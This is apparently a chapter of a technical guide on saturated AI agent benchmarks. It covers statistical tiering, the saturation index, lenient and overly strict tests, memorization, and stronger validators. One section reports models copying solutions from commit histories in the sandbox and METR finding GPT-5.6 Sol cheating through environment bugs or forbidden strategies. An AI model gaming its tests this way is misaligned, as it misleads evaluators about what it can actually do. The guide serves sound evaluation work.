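Comparing many pairs of models also produces some false differences. Ten models form 45 pairs, and the leader is whichever model happened to score best. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) shuffle the models' labels within each task, which removes any real difference. They then record the largest gap, relative to its noise, among all the pairs. After many shuffles, they count an observed gap as significant only if it exceeds the largest gap in 95% of the shuffles. They repeat the procedure for the pairs still undecided. In simulations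 with ten equally good agents, this method wrongly split the group 3% to 6% of the time, compared with 11% to 24% for a standard correction applied only to the comparisons with tier leaders.

The choice of correction can change the number of tiers. Liu and colleagues found three tiers among the top 30 SWE-bench Verified entries without a correction and two tiers after applying a correction, so a report should name the test and the correction alongside the tiers.

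### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues condense the closeness of the top scores into one number between 0 and 1. They take the best score s1 and the fifth-best s5, and divide the gap by its standard error:

```
SE = sqrt( s1(1 - s1)/m + s5(1 - s5)/m )
R  = (s1 - s5) / SE
saturation index = exp(-R²)
```

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. The effective size m is normally the square root of the number of tasks, so a suite of 100 tasks counts as 10. In the example below, the suite has 100 tasks, the best model scores 98% and the fifth-best scores 94%.

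| | m = 10 (default) | m = 100 (all tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the gap | 0.087 | 0.028 |
| R | 0.46 | 1.45 |
| Saturation index | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| Akhtar and colleagues' label | High | Low |

Changing one setting gives the same scores opposite labels. Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of each benchmark's size because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with full sizes the largest would almost automatically look unsaturated. This is reasonable for comparing benchmarks, but it doesn't estimate how many independent tasks a suite contains.

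Their sensitivity test showed the same dependence. Switching from the square root to the full size left the order of the benchmarks largely intact (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18.3% of them kept the same label. The index is therefore better at ranking suites than at deciding whether one suite has a problem.

An ordinary unpaired test would not distinguish the models in the example, even though their index is "low", because R is 1.45 and the test requires 1.96. Any index above about 0.02 means the gap is below that threshold, so most of the "low" band, from 0.01 to 0.3, consists of statistical ties. A builder who has the verdict for each task should use a paired test to decide whether models differ, and use the index to compare suites or follow one suite over time. The builder should also keep m fixed and report its value.

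With the default setting, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had an index of 0.7 or more, and 14 of those reached 0.9. The share with high values was 42.9% among benchmarks released in the past 24 months and 54.5% among those older than 60 months, but the trend with age was not statistically significant. The sample consists of well-known text benchmarks with public leaderboards, so the rate may differ for private agent suites.

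Some of the 29 benchmarks may not be at a ceiling. The formula uses the best observed score in place of the highest possible one, so it doesn't distinguish saturation from stagnation, where scores are tied well below the top of the scale. With the default setting, the index is 0.74 for the refund suite and 0.98 for the incident suite, even though the incident scores are all below 50%.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) applies the index to different kinds of work and finds both patterns. The mathematics benchmarks with high values all had near-perfect top scores. All but one of the writing benchmarks also had high values, but most of their top scores were well below the maximum. Majumdar attributes this to good writing being subjective in ways that no model can resolve from the prompt. Noisy grading could produce the same result.

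The index should therefore appear beside the best score and the highest attainable score. If false fails cap the score at 95%, agents tied at 94% are already at the ceiling. The top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified also form one tier, at 76% to 80%, but Dong and colleagues found that together they solve 91% of the tasks, so a better agent could still score higher.

### Diagnostics for each check

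A total score can hide which checks still separate models. The simplest diagnostic is the share of models that pass each check, since a check that every model passes or every model fails can't help rank them.

The correlation between a check and the rest of the score shows whether better models are more likely to pass it. Including the check itself in that score would raise the correlation. The table gives invented results for three checks and six models.

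| Model | Other checks passed (of 40) | Both refunds exist | No other record changed | Exact wording of the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 39 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| I | 37 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| J | 35 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| K | 32 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| L | 29 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| M | 26 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| **Correlation** | | None | 0.63 | -0.67 |

The first check has no correlation because every model passes it. Models that do well elsewhere score higher on the second. Weaker models score higher on the third, perhaps because the stronger ones write their own correct messages and the rule accepts only one exact sentence.

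If a benchmark measures a single ability and fits the simplest item response model, no task should have a negative correlation with the total, except by chance. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) therefore treats a negative value as a warning sign. Balkır and colleagues remove such items before ranking models. The builder of a validator should read some of the runs before removing a check, because the rule may be wrong, or it may test something valuable that the other checks don't. For example, an agent that stops to ask before a large refund could pass a check for doing so but lose points elsewhere for being slow. With only six models, chance can easily produce correlations as large as those in the table, so they are a reason to read the runs but not enough to conclude that a check is faulty.

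The result also depends on which models the builder includes. In the SWE-bench data, 94% of the 500 tasks separated at least some of the 134 submissions. The top ten all passed the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51, which left 164 that could distinguish them. The other 336 scored higher on average than those 164 on the usual measure of discrimination (2.52 compared with 1.82), because they separated old, weak systems from recent ones. Liu and colleagues recommend counting the tasks that are informative for the models being compared. A builder choosing between three current models should calculate the diagnostics without the old, weak models.

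Deleting the tasks that every model passes makes the scores look more spread out but adds no evidence. If the builder removes 40 such tasks from the refund suite, model A scores 10 of 10 and model E 8 of 10. The gap grows from 4 points to 20, but the models' results still differ on two tasks and the p-value is still 0.5. When Liu and colleagues rescored the top 30 on a smaller set of informative tasks, the spread grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but they still could not separate any neighboring pair.

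Outsiders can calculate these diagnostics only if the builder publishes the verdict for every task. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that such data should accompany every benchmark. Its repository, OpenEval, holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models.

### How one benchmark lost resolution as models improved

*SimGuide* (Shah, 2026) measured this loss of resolution in a benchmark for personal assistants. The benchmark has 47 planning tasks for nine invented users, whose preferences change with the situation. The same person may want a different flight for a client meeting than for a family trip, and some preferences conflict.

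Shah gave each model the user's preferences in six forms and compared the main form with the other five. The main form listed the preferences by situation and specified which situation takes priority. The alternatives included no preferences, a single merged profile, a selection of the user's past decisions, and the main form with worked examples added. Shah counted a comparison as resolved if the difference was larger than the smallest one the benchmark could detect with 80% probability.

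| | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score with the main form | 0.710 | 0.828 | 0.954 |
| Tasks with full marks | 2 of 47 | 8 of 47 | 35 of 47 |
| Comparisons resolved | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Gain from worked examples | 0.094 | 0.028 | 0.002 |
| Smallest detectable gain | 0.078 | 0.047 | 0.017 |

The number of resolved comparisons fell as the models got stronger. Counting every statistically significant difference still gives a drop, from five to four to three, so the decline doesn't depend on Shah's stricter threshold.

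The smallest detectable gain was lowest for Claude because most tasks already had full marks under both forms, so their scores hardly varied and had little room to rise. A reader who saw only the last row could wrongly conclude that the benchmark was most precise for Claude. The count of tasks with full marks shows the problem, and Shah recommends reporting it beside the average.

Claude's gain may be small because the tasks leave no room for an improvement to show, or because a strong model doesn't need examples to apply a stated preference. Shah looked for evidence of the first explanation by comparing tasks. Worked examples added 0.061 on tasks where scores under other forms had left more room for improvement, and 0.022 on the rest. The correlation between room for improvement and gain was weak (0.24), so it supports the first explanation but doesn't rule out the second.

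The main score in this study comes from a judge model, not fixed rules. The judge's scores agreed only modestly with those of a second judge (Cohen's kappa of 0.29) and were systematically higher, so some of the full marks may reflect leniency. Claude also had only one run per task, while the other two models had five. The same calculations work for a rule-based validator, where they are at least as necessary because the scores are often just pass or fail.

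### What to report beside a pass rate

The table shows a short report for the refund suite, with invented figures where the earlier example gave none.

| Report | Refund suite |
|---|---|
| Tasks, runs per task and invalid runs | 50 tasks from 50 templates, 1 run each, 0 invalid |
| Best score, with a 95% exact interval | 100% (92.9% to 100%) |
| Highest attainable score | 100%, if the validator has no false fails |
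| Tasks that all models passed, that none passed, and that separate them | 46, 0 and 4 |
| Checks that no model ever failed | 6 of 9 |
| Tiers, with the test used | 1 (exact McNemar test against the leader, 5% level, no correction) |
| Smallest significant gap below the best score | 12 points |
| Saturation index, with effective size | 0.74 (m = √50) |

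## Finding out why every model passes

The figures for the refund suite show that it can't separate the five models, but not why. The right fix depends on the cause. For example, if a check is too lenient, harder tasks graded by the same check will have the same problem.

Six explanations cover most ties near the top of a scale.

| Explanation | Observation that supports it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
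| The models can do the tasks | Readers find correct work in a random sample of passes, and new tasks of the same kind give similar scores | Harder tasks |
| The checks are too lenient | Readers find wrong runs among the passes | Stricter checks |
| Wrong checks hold every model below 100% | The models fail the same few tasks, and readers find correct work among those fails | Repair or remove the tasks, then rescore |
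| The models saw the tasks or answers in training | A model recites details that the task does not give, or does worse on new tasks of equal difficulty | New, unpublished tasks |
| Runs pass without doing the work | The traces show agents finding the answer or exploiting the grading | Close the loophole and rerun |
| The score stops at the reference solution | Passing runs differ widely in speed or quality | A score with room above the reference |

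Several of these explanations can apply to the same suite. Suppose all five models in the shop pass 48 of 50 tasks and fail the same two. The builder reads the ten failed runs and finds correct refunds that the validator rejected, then samples the passing runs and finds agents that messaged a customer twice. Some of the suite's checks are too strict and others are too lenient, so the builder can't yet use the tie to judge the models.

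The tasks that every model fails are a good place to start, because there are usually few of them, so someone can read every run. Writing new tasks to test for memorization takes the most work and can come last.

### How close the leading coding agents are

SWE-bench Verified is the best-studied case. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong and colleagues analyzed the official leaderboard as of September 1, 2026. The top ten agents spanned 3.6 percentage points and formed one tier, down from 19.2 points and three tiers two years earlier.

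None of the 45 pairs of models in the top ten differed significantly. The test had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 6.3 points, but the largest gap between neighbors in the ranking was 1.4. The single tier is uncertain, because resampling the tasks gave two tiers 59% of the time.

The top ten on Terminal-Bench 2.0 also formed one tier. On OSWorld-Verified, two agents ranked above a group that tied, though only seven of the ten agents had the data for this comparison.

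Each leaderboard entry combines a model with a scaffold, so two entries can tie even when their models differ in ability. Liu and colleagues studied the SWE-bench leaderboard and found nine scaffolds that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These solved between 168 and 317 tasks, a spread of 29.8 percentage points, while the top thirty entries spanned only 8.8. Each team chose and tuned its own combination, so the scaffold may not account for the whole spread. Still, a builder comparing models should give them all the same scaffold before looking for other causes of a tie.

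### Whether the models can do the tasks

Even the top ten agents together solve only 91% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but the leading agents mostly solve the same ones. For each pair of leading agents, Liu and colleagues calculated the share of the weaker agent's solved tasks that the stronger agent had also solved. The median was 93.5%, compared with the 77.4% expected if successes had been spread randomly across tasks.

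The tasks that every agent solved seem to be easy. When OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024, software engineers estimated how long each fix would take a person. They estimated under 15 minutes for 49% of the 285 tasks that all of Liu and colleagues' top ten agents solved, and over four hours for none of them. Among the 51 tasks that none of the ten solved, the engineers estimated under 15 minutes for 14% and over an hour for 33%.

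Because the engineers made these estimates before the agents existed, Liu and colleagues use them to argue that broken tasks are not the main reason so many tasks fail to separate the leaders. The argument is convincing for the 285 successes but weaker for the 51 shared failures, because a task can be both hard and broken. A long fix also makes the tests more likely to require a detail missing from the bug report.

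### Checks that accept wrong work

Lenient tests account for part of the tie. Strengthened tests from the SWE-ABS project rejected 17.7% of the passing fixes from the median agent in the top thirty. When Dong and colleagues rescored the agents to reflect these rejections, the top tier shrank from 23 agents to five, but no two agents with adjacent ranks became distinguishable.

Maintainers of the projects can also judge the fixes. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, paid four maintainers to review fixes that had passed the benchmark's tests, and found that they would not merge many of them. The maintainers covered three projects, which account for 95 of the 500 tasks. The result shows that passing the tests is a lower standard than being ready to use. It doesn't give a rate of false passes, because a maintainer may reject a working fix for its style.

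To find out whether a lenient check is hiding a difference between models, the builder can apply a stricter check to the archived runs and compare how many passes each model loses. If every model loses three, the old check inflated the scores but did not cause the tie. If model A loses one and model E loses 12, the old check was hiding a difference between them.

### Checks that reject correct work

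By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) examines whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark. OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported.

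They found serious flaws in at least 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the bug report, so a working fix that uses a different name fails immediately.

In another 26 tasks, the tests covered behavior that the description didn't mention. One of these came from a code change that fixed three bugs in the same mathematical function. The task describes only one of the bugs, but the tests check all three. The remaining seven tasks had miscellaneous problems.

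OpenAI chose tasks that were hard for o3, so the 59.4% error rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of all 500. If no model could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, just above the top scores on the leaderboard.

Anthropic has reported a score above that limit, 93.9%, for its model Claude Mythos Preview, so the model must have passed at least about 50 of the 82 flawed tasks. It may have used the surrounding code to guess what the tests required, or learned the fixes in training. A flawed test can also reject many correct fixes and still accept others. Counting flawed tasks therefore gives only a rough estimate of the highest attainable score.

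Opinions of the benchmark have changed with the evidence. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own model evaluations, once described the benchmark's error rate as relatively low, but its *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the label "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark, as a replacement. Later in 2026, it withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. Researchers working with AI agents confirmed problems in 200 of them (27.4% of the benchmark), and a separate group of engineers confirmed 249 (34.1%). Neither group reviewed the other 445 tasks in the same depth, so the true share could be higher.

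Errors in SWE-bench Pro can make scores too low or too high. Some tests are too strict, and some task descriptions leave out requirements or mislead the agent. Other tests cover so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers chose low coverage as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the AI-assisted reviewers did so for 4.1%.

Frontier models went from 23.3% to 80.3% on these tasks in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. A high score therefore doesn't prove that a suite's checks are sound. A builder who repaired only the overly strict tests would raise scores but leave the false passes in place.

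An answer key can have the same fault. FrontierMath is a benchmark of original mathematics problems that can take researchers hours or days. For each problem, a model submits a short program that returns its answer and gets one point or none. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that in May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

Epoch AI released the corrected set in June. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. These changes affected 19 of the 50 hardest problems. Expert mathematicians had written and vetted all of the problems, so even carefully written problems need an audit.

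According to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a news aggregator's summary of Epoch's posts, the corrections raised scores and left the rankings broadly similar. One would expect this from correcting a faulty answer key, since a faulty key lowers every capable model's score. But the old scores would have misled anyone who read them as a measure of what the models couldn't do.

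The usual remedy is to correct the check and rescore the archived runs. *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of bug fixes made over several turns of conversation, allows another remedy when a fix works but doesn't match the interface that the tests expect. A judge model may propose changing the test to suit the agent's code. The system then runs the changed test and counts a pass as equivalent. A second model, from a different developer, reviews each verdict before it takes effect. This gives correct work credit it would otherwise lose, but because a model helps to write the rule, an outsider has to audit the changed test as well as the result.

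### Tasks and answers that models saw in training

SWE-bench's bug reports and fixes are public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI first suspected a problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly specify. The model's reasoning included the correct guess that this parameter might have been added around version 4.1 of the software.

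OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had the official fix and 15 turns to draw out whatever the other model had memorized. A judge model rated how much new detail each reply contained. When recall was strong, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. All three models could reproduce the fix or exact details for at least some tasks. Claude, for instance, quoted a comment from the original code word for word.

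Recall proves that a model saw the material, but doesn't show how much this raised its score. OpenAI says it found evidence that models do better on tasks they have seen, but it published no estimate of the effect.

Liu and colleagues looked for an effect of memorization in the leaderboard results. If memorization had made tasks easier, older fixes should have higher success rates, because models have had more time to encounter them. The correlation between a fix's year and the top ten's success rate was -0.069 (95% interval -0.148 to 0.012), so they could not detect a link with age. This is weak evidence against memorization, because all the tasks may be old enough for current models to have seen them. The same paper cites an experiment in which models, given only the bug report, correctly named the faulty file 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and 53% of the time on unfamiliar projects,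 though the files in the unfamiliar projects may also have been harder to guess.

Anthropic disputes that memorization explains Claude Mythos Preview's gains. It estimated the probability that each of the model's fixes was memorized, then rescored the model without the fixes above a threshold. According to *Section 6*, a summary of the capabilities chapter in the model's system card, the gains remained at every threshold. This tests for memorization more directly than the age of the fixes does, but it depends on how well the detector recognizes a memorized fix that the model has reworded.

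New tasks would test for prior exposure better than either method. In the shop, the builder could write 50 new refund tasks, keep them private, and match them to the old ones in amounts, number of steps and type of complaint. If the models pass 98% of the old tasks and 80% of the new ones, prior exposure is a likely cause. Without the matching, the models might pass fewer of the new tasks because those tasks are harder.

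### Runs that pass without doing the work

A model can also cheat to pass checks that were written in good faith. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. Unlike memorized answers, these solutions were in the sandbox, so the builder can remove them and rerun the same tasks.

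How the builder scores such runs can matter more than any difference between models. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that it completes half the time. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

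The estimate depends almost entirely on how those runs count:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Its standard method is to count the cheating runs as failures. This measures how often the model does the work within the rules, but it can understate the model's ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Discarding the runs removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. Counting them as successes measures the model's ability to satisfy the grader by any means.

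METR also believes that a model's cheating rate depends partly on how the prompts and tasks are worded. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

As with interrupted runs, the builder of the refund suite should decide in advance how to score cheating runs. Counting them as failures makes sense when the instructions clearly forbid the method. The builder should report the number of cheating runs beside the score, along with the score under the other scoring rules. If two models tie under one rule and are 20 points apart under another, the builder should fix the loophole and repeat the runs before comparing the models.

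### Scores that stop at the reference solution

Some checks compare a measured quantity, such as a program's running time, with a threshold. Every run that meets the threshold gets the same pass, even if it beats the task author's solution by a wide margin. Dong and colleagues classified the tests of all 89 Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks and found that 18 work this way. They found none in a sample of 30 from SWE-bench Verified, whose tests check for correct behavior. Reducing measurements to a pass or fail could therefore contribute to the tie on Terminal-Bench but probably explains little of the one on SWE-bench Verified.

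### When a ceiling is good news

Sometimes every model passes because every model can do the work. If the validator is sound and the tasks are new to the models, the suite can still serve as a minimum standard. The shop only needs to know that any agent it puts in front of customers can handle simple refunds, and it can compare the qualifying agents on something else.

Testing whether an agent meets a minimum pass rate requires enough tasks. A perfect score on 50 tasks is compatible with a true pass rate of 93%. If the shop requires at least 99%, an agent has to pass about 370 independent tasks without a failure to show with the same confidence that it meets the standard.

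SWE-bench's regression tests, which already pass before the fix, are checks of this kind. An agent that changes nothing passes all of them, so passing them is no evidence that an agent can repair a bug. They are still worth running because they catch fixes that break something else.

The refund suite can do the same job whenever the shop changes its model, prompt or tools. Because the suite is at its ceiling, the builder can read the trace of any task that newly fails after passing every earlier run, without waiting for a statistically significant drop. The builder should rerun the reference solution at the same time, because if that fails too, the fault is probably in the sandbox or the validator.

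## Making the checks or the tasks harder

A builder whose suite needs both stricter checks and harder tasks should start with the checks, because hard tasks can have lenient checks too.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) added tests to two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and a sample of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, then regraded the fixes that had passed the official tests. At the end of 2025, the best agent solved 78.8% of Verified but only 45.9% of Pro, the harder benchmark. The added tests lowered agents' scores by an average of 14.6 percentage points on Verified and 16.5 on the Pro sample. This comparison is rough because the Pro sample contained only tasks that at least one agent had passed, but it gives no sign that Pro's official tests were stricter.

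### Trying more inputs

Many tests of generated code are lenient because they try only a few inputs. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), Liu, Xia and colleagues studied HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems with an average of 9.6 tests each. In one problem, the program must return the elements two lists have in common, in sorted order. ChatGPT's program sorted them and then converted the result to a set, a data type that doesn't preserve order. HumanEval's tests did not expose the mistake.

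EvalPlus prompts a model for some unusual test inputs, then produces many more through small edits, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. The reference solution supplies the expected outputs. With an average of 764.1 tests per problem, the scores of 26 models fell, and the largest drop ranged from 19.3% to 28.9% depending on how many attempts each model had. Two open models that had ranked no higher than ChatGPT moved ahead of it. A reduced set of about 16 tests per problem was nearly as effective, so a builder can generate many tests and keep only those that catch something new.

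Some generated inputs are unfair. If a function is only meant for positive numbers, its output for -3 shouldn't count for or against it. EvalPlus therefore attaches conditions such as "n > 0" to each problem and discards inputs that break them.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to whole software projects. A model writes new tests, and the tool flags any test on which an agent's fix and the official fix behave differently. Two people then review the flagged cases. In one task, a curve-fitting function had to handle missing data. An agent's fix passed the official test, which removed values from both columns at once, but crashed when only one column had gaps.

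UTBoost found 36 tasks with inadequate tests in two versions of SWE-bench, and 345 faulty fixes that the benchmark had counted as successes. The researchers found some of these fixes only after repairing the program that reads test results from a log. The program had recorded a stray message, "Regression for #9362", as the name of a test. A builder looking for false passes should therefore check the code that collects the results as well as the tests.

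### Planted errors that survive

Adding more inputs helps only if some of them expose wrong solutions. SWE-ABS uses mutation testing to find such inputs. A model writes variants of the official fix that pass all the original tests, and three models vote on whether each variant is correct. If a wrong variant also passes the strengthened tests, a model writes a new test that rejects it. If a correct variant fails them, a model loosens the test that was too strict.

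One task asks the agent to change how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program. That program accepts only text, so the official fix converts the password to text first. The original test tried only the password "secret", which is already text, so twenty-five agents' fixes passed without the conversion. A new test with a numeric password rejects those fixes.

Before planting errors, SWE-ABS also adds tests that run untested lines of code connected to the fix. Such a test catches a fault only if it also checks the result. This step contributed little. Tests that a model wrote without either technique rejected at least one accepted fix on 190 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Adding tests for the untested lines raised the number to 198, and planting errors raised it to 251.

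The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 accepted fixes by the top 30 agents (19.8%). The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, dropping it to fifth place. The researchers found that their own tests for 53 tasks required details of the official fix, so they corrected those tests and kept the tasks. Without these tasks, the tests rejected 1,683 fixes (15.2%), so about a tenth of the tasks account for nearly a quarter of the rejections. Some of those rejections may still be false fails.

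When Dong and colleagues rescored the leaderboard with these tests, the top tier shrank, but agents next to each other in the ranking were still too close to separate. Rescoring reversed the order of 8 of the 18 neighboring pairs whose scores had differed, but deleting the same share of passes at random reversed about as many. The stricter tests thus improved the division into tiers, but the former leader's drop to fifth place is weak evidence that the four agents now above it are better.

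### Disagreement between accepted solutions

Comparing accepted solutions with each other avoids relying on a single reference solution, which may be wrong. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes programs that all passed a benchmark's tests but gave different outputs on a new input. If the problem has only one right answer, at least one of those programs is wrong.

Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, used this method on AtCoder, a programming contest site. They gave a coding agent a problem's description and one correct solution, and asked it for up to 50 inputs that might break a faulty program. The agent never saw the official tests or the programs under audit. The researchers then ran its inputs on 20,375 programs that AtCoder had accepted as solutions to 106 problems.

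A program that gave an unexpected output counted as faulty only after several further steps:

1. Eight accepted solutions established the expected output.
2. A separate program, written from the problem description alone, confirmed that the input was legal.
3. Other accepted programs voted on the output. If most sided with the suspect, the researchers withdrew the accusation.
4. If the answer remained in dispute, a slow but simple program that tries every possibility settled it.

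With OpenAI's Codex as the agent, 729 programs gave repeatable unexpected results. The wider vote cleared 125 of them, including 123 from a single problem where the first eight solutions were in the minority. Another 15 differed only by rounding. The remaining 589, or 2.9% of the accepted programs, were false passes. Five agents together found 906 false passes. Across the five, the researchers dropped another 1,094 suspects because every input that exposed them was illegal. Including these suspects would have made the count misleading.

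The official tests still caught slightly more of the logic errors in programs that AtCoder had rejected, 93.6% compared with 91.9% to 93.2% for the agents' tests. Random inputs scored about 11 percentage points below the official tests. The official tests also rejected 1,136 faulty programs that Codex's inputs missed, so a builder should keep the existing tests and add an agent's tests to them.

For the refund task, the builder can group all accepted runs by their final database, leaving out the volatile columns. If 40 runs end in one state and two end in another, the two are worth reading because they may be valid alternatives or contain an error that no check covers. The larger group can also be wrong. In another of Xie and colleagues' experiments, model-written programs shared a wrong answer and outvoted the correct one in 15 cases.

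Two bug fixes can also behave differently without either being wrong, if the bug report doesn't specify the behavior. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) presents PatchDiff, a tool that generates tests on which two fixes behave differently. Such a test is good evidence that the fixes differ, but someone still has to decide whether the task rules out either behavior.

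### Properties that hold for every input

The builder can also check a general rule that needs no list of expected answers. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026) defines property-based testing as an approximation of this statement:

```
for every input x:
    if x meets the precondition, then P(x, f(x)) is true
```

Here f is the program under test and P is the property. The test has a generator, which produces many valid inputs, and an oracle, which checks P on each one. Any input that violates P is a counterexample.

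*PBT-Bench* (2026) lists several common properties, including round trips, in which undoing an operation restores the original, and limits on the output. *Code2Bench* (2025) uses another kind, which requires the program to match a reference on every generated input. The table applies five properties to a task in which an agent has to repair the shop's refund software. Each is useful, but a wrong program can satisfy any one of them.

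| Property | Example | A wrong program that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded output | No refund exceeds the amount paid | One that refunds nothing |
| Monotonicity | A dearer order never gets a smaller refund | One that refunds half of every order |
| Commutativity | Refunding two orders in either sequence gives the same database | One that refunds both to the wrong card |
| Round trip | Saving a refund and loading it again returns the same record | One that saves and loads the wrong amount |
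| Match with the reference | The refund equals the reference program's refund | One that shares the reference program's mistake |

The generator uses random numbers, so the builder has to save either the inputs or the random seed. Otherwise the same program could pass one day and fail the next, and the validator would no longer be deterministic. Precise preconditions matter for the same reason as in EvalPlus. The study reproduces instructions for a bug-hunting agent to prefer tests that use only valid inputs, even if the tests miss some of them.

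The builder can also check properties against the final database of an ordinary run. The property "No order has refunds totaling more than its price" applies to every task in the shop, so the builder can write it once for the whole suite.

### What happens when every check must pass

Combining checks can separate models even if each check alone is easy. Suppose a task has 20 independent checks. One model passes each check 99% of the time and another passes each 97% of the time. The probability of passing all 20 is the single rate multiplied by itself 20 times:

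```
0.99^20 = 0.82
0.97^20 = 0.54
```

If a task must pass all 20 checks, a 2-point gap on each check becomes a 27-point gap on the task. By Kotawala's formula, the builder would need about 40 tasks to detect the difference, compared with about 760 if each task had only one check.

The gain comes from running 20 checks on each task rather than from requiring all 20 to pass. If the builder averaged the 20 results on each task instead, about 40 tasks would also be enough, although the scores would be 99% and 97%. Joint grading still suits mandatory requirements, as in *CXBench*.

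Real checks are rarely independent. An agent that misreads the order number will probably fail the checks on the amount, the card and the message together. The middle row of the table shows the effect of this dependence when half of each check's failures come from runs that fail all 20 checks and the other half occur independently.

| How failures occur | 99% model passes all | 97% model passes all | Gap |
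|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 81.8% | 54.4% | 27.4 points |
| Half together, half independently | 90.0% | 72.5% | 17.5 points |
| Always together | 99.0% | 97.0% | 2.0 points |

In the last row, 19 of the 20 checks add nothing. The builder can measure how much the checks overlap by comparing the share of archived runs that pass every check with the share expected if the checks were independent. New checks help most when they catch runs that pass all the others.

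FrontierCode, a coding benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, uses joint requirements. Maintainers of open-source projects mark some criteria as "blockers", which code must meet before they would accept it, and a solution that fails any blocker scores zero (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). In June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest.

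Some of FrontierCode's blockers are simple rules that other suites could borrow. One limits which files the agent may change and by how much. Another runs the agent's own tests on the original, broken code and requires them to fail. A test that passes there cannot detect the bug. Other criteria in FrontierCode rely on judge models. The scores are the company's own results, and they reflect both the difficulty of the work and the strictness of the grading.

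### Requirements the agent never saw

Validator errors also compound as checks are added. If each of 20 checks independently rejects 1% of correct runs, a flawless agent passes all 20 only 82% of the time. Adding checks can therefore lower the maximum expected pass rate from 100% to a level that is harder to recognize as a ceiling.

False fails often come from requirements that the agent had no way of knowing. In the shop, a new check might require the agent to issue the refund before it messages the customer. That is a sensible policy, but if neither the instruction nor the shop's rules mention it, an agent would pass only by luck. The models' scores would spread out, which would look like a difference in ability.

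It isn't always clear whether a requirement is hidden. One FrontierCode task asks for a function called `LOG_WARNING` and tells the agent to use it for every warning in the program. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the others directly. The user would see the same text, but the solution failed a blocker that required the function for the whole message. Lu and colleagues defend the blocker because a later change to the function could break the model's version. They expect an agent to infer what a maintainer wants from the same material a human contributor would have.

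That is reasonable to test, but it is a different skill from writing working code. A builder who wants to test it should give the agent the project's guidelines and have people attempt the task with only those guidelines. If competent people also fail the check, the instruction should state the requirement.

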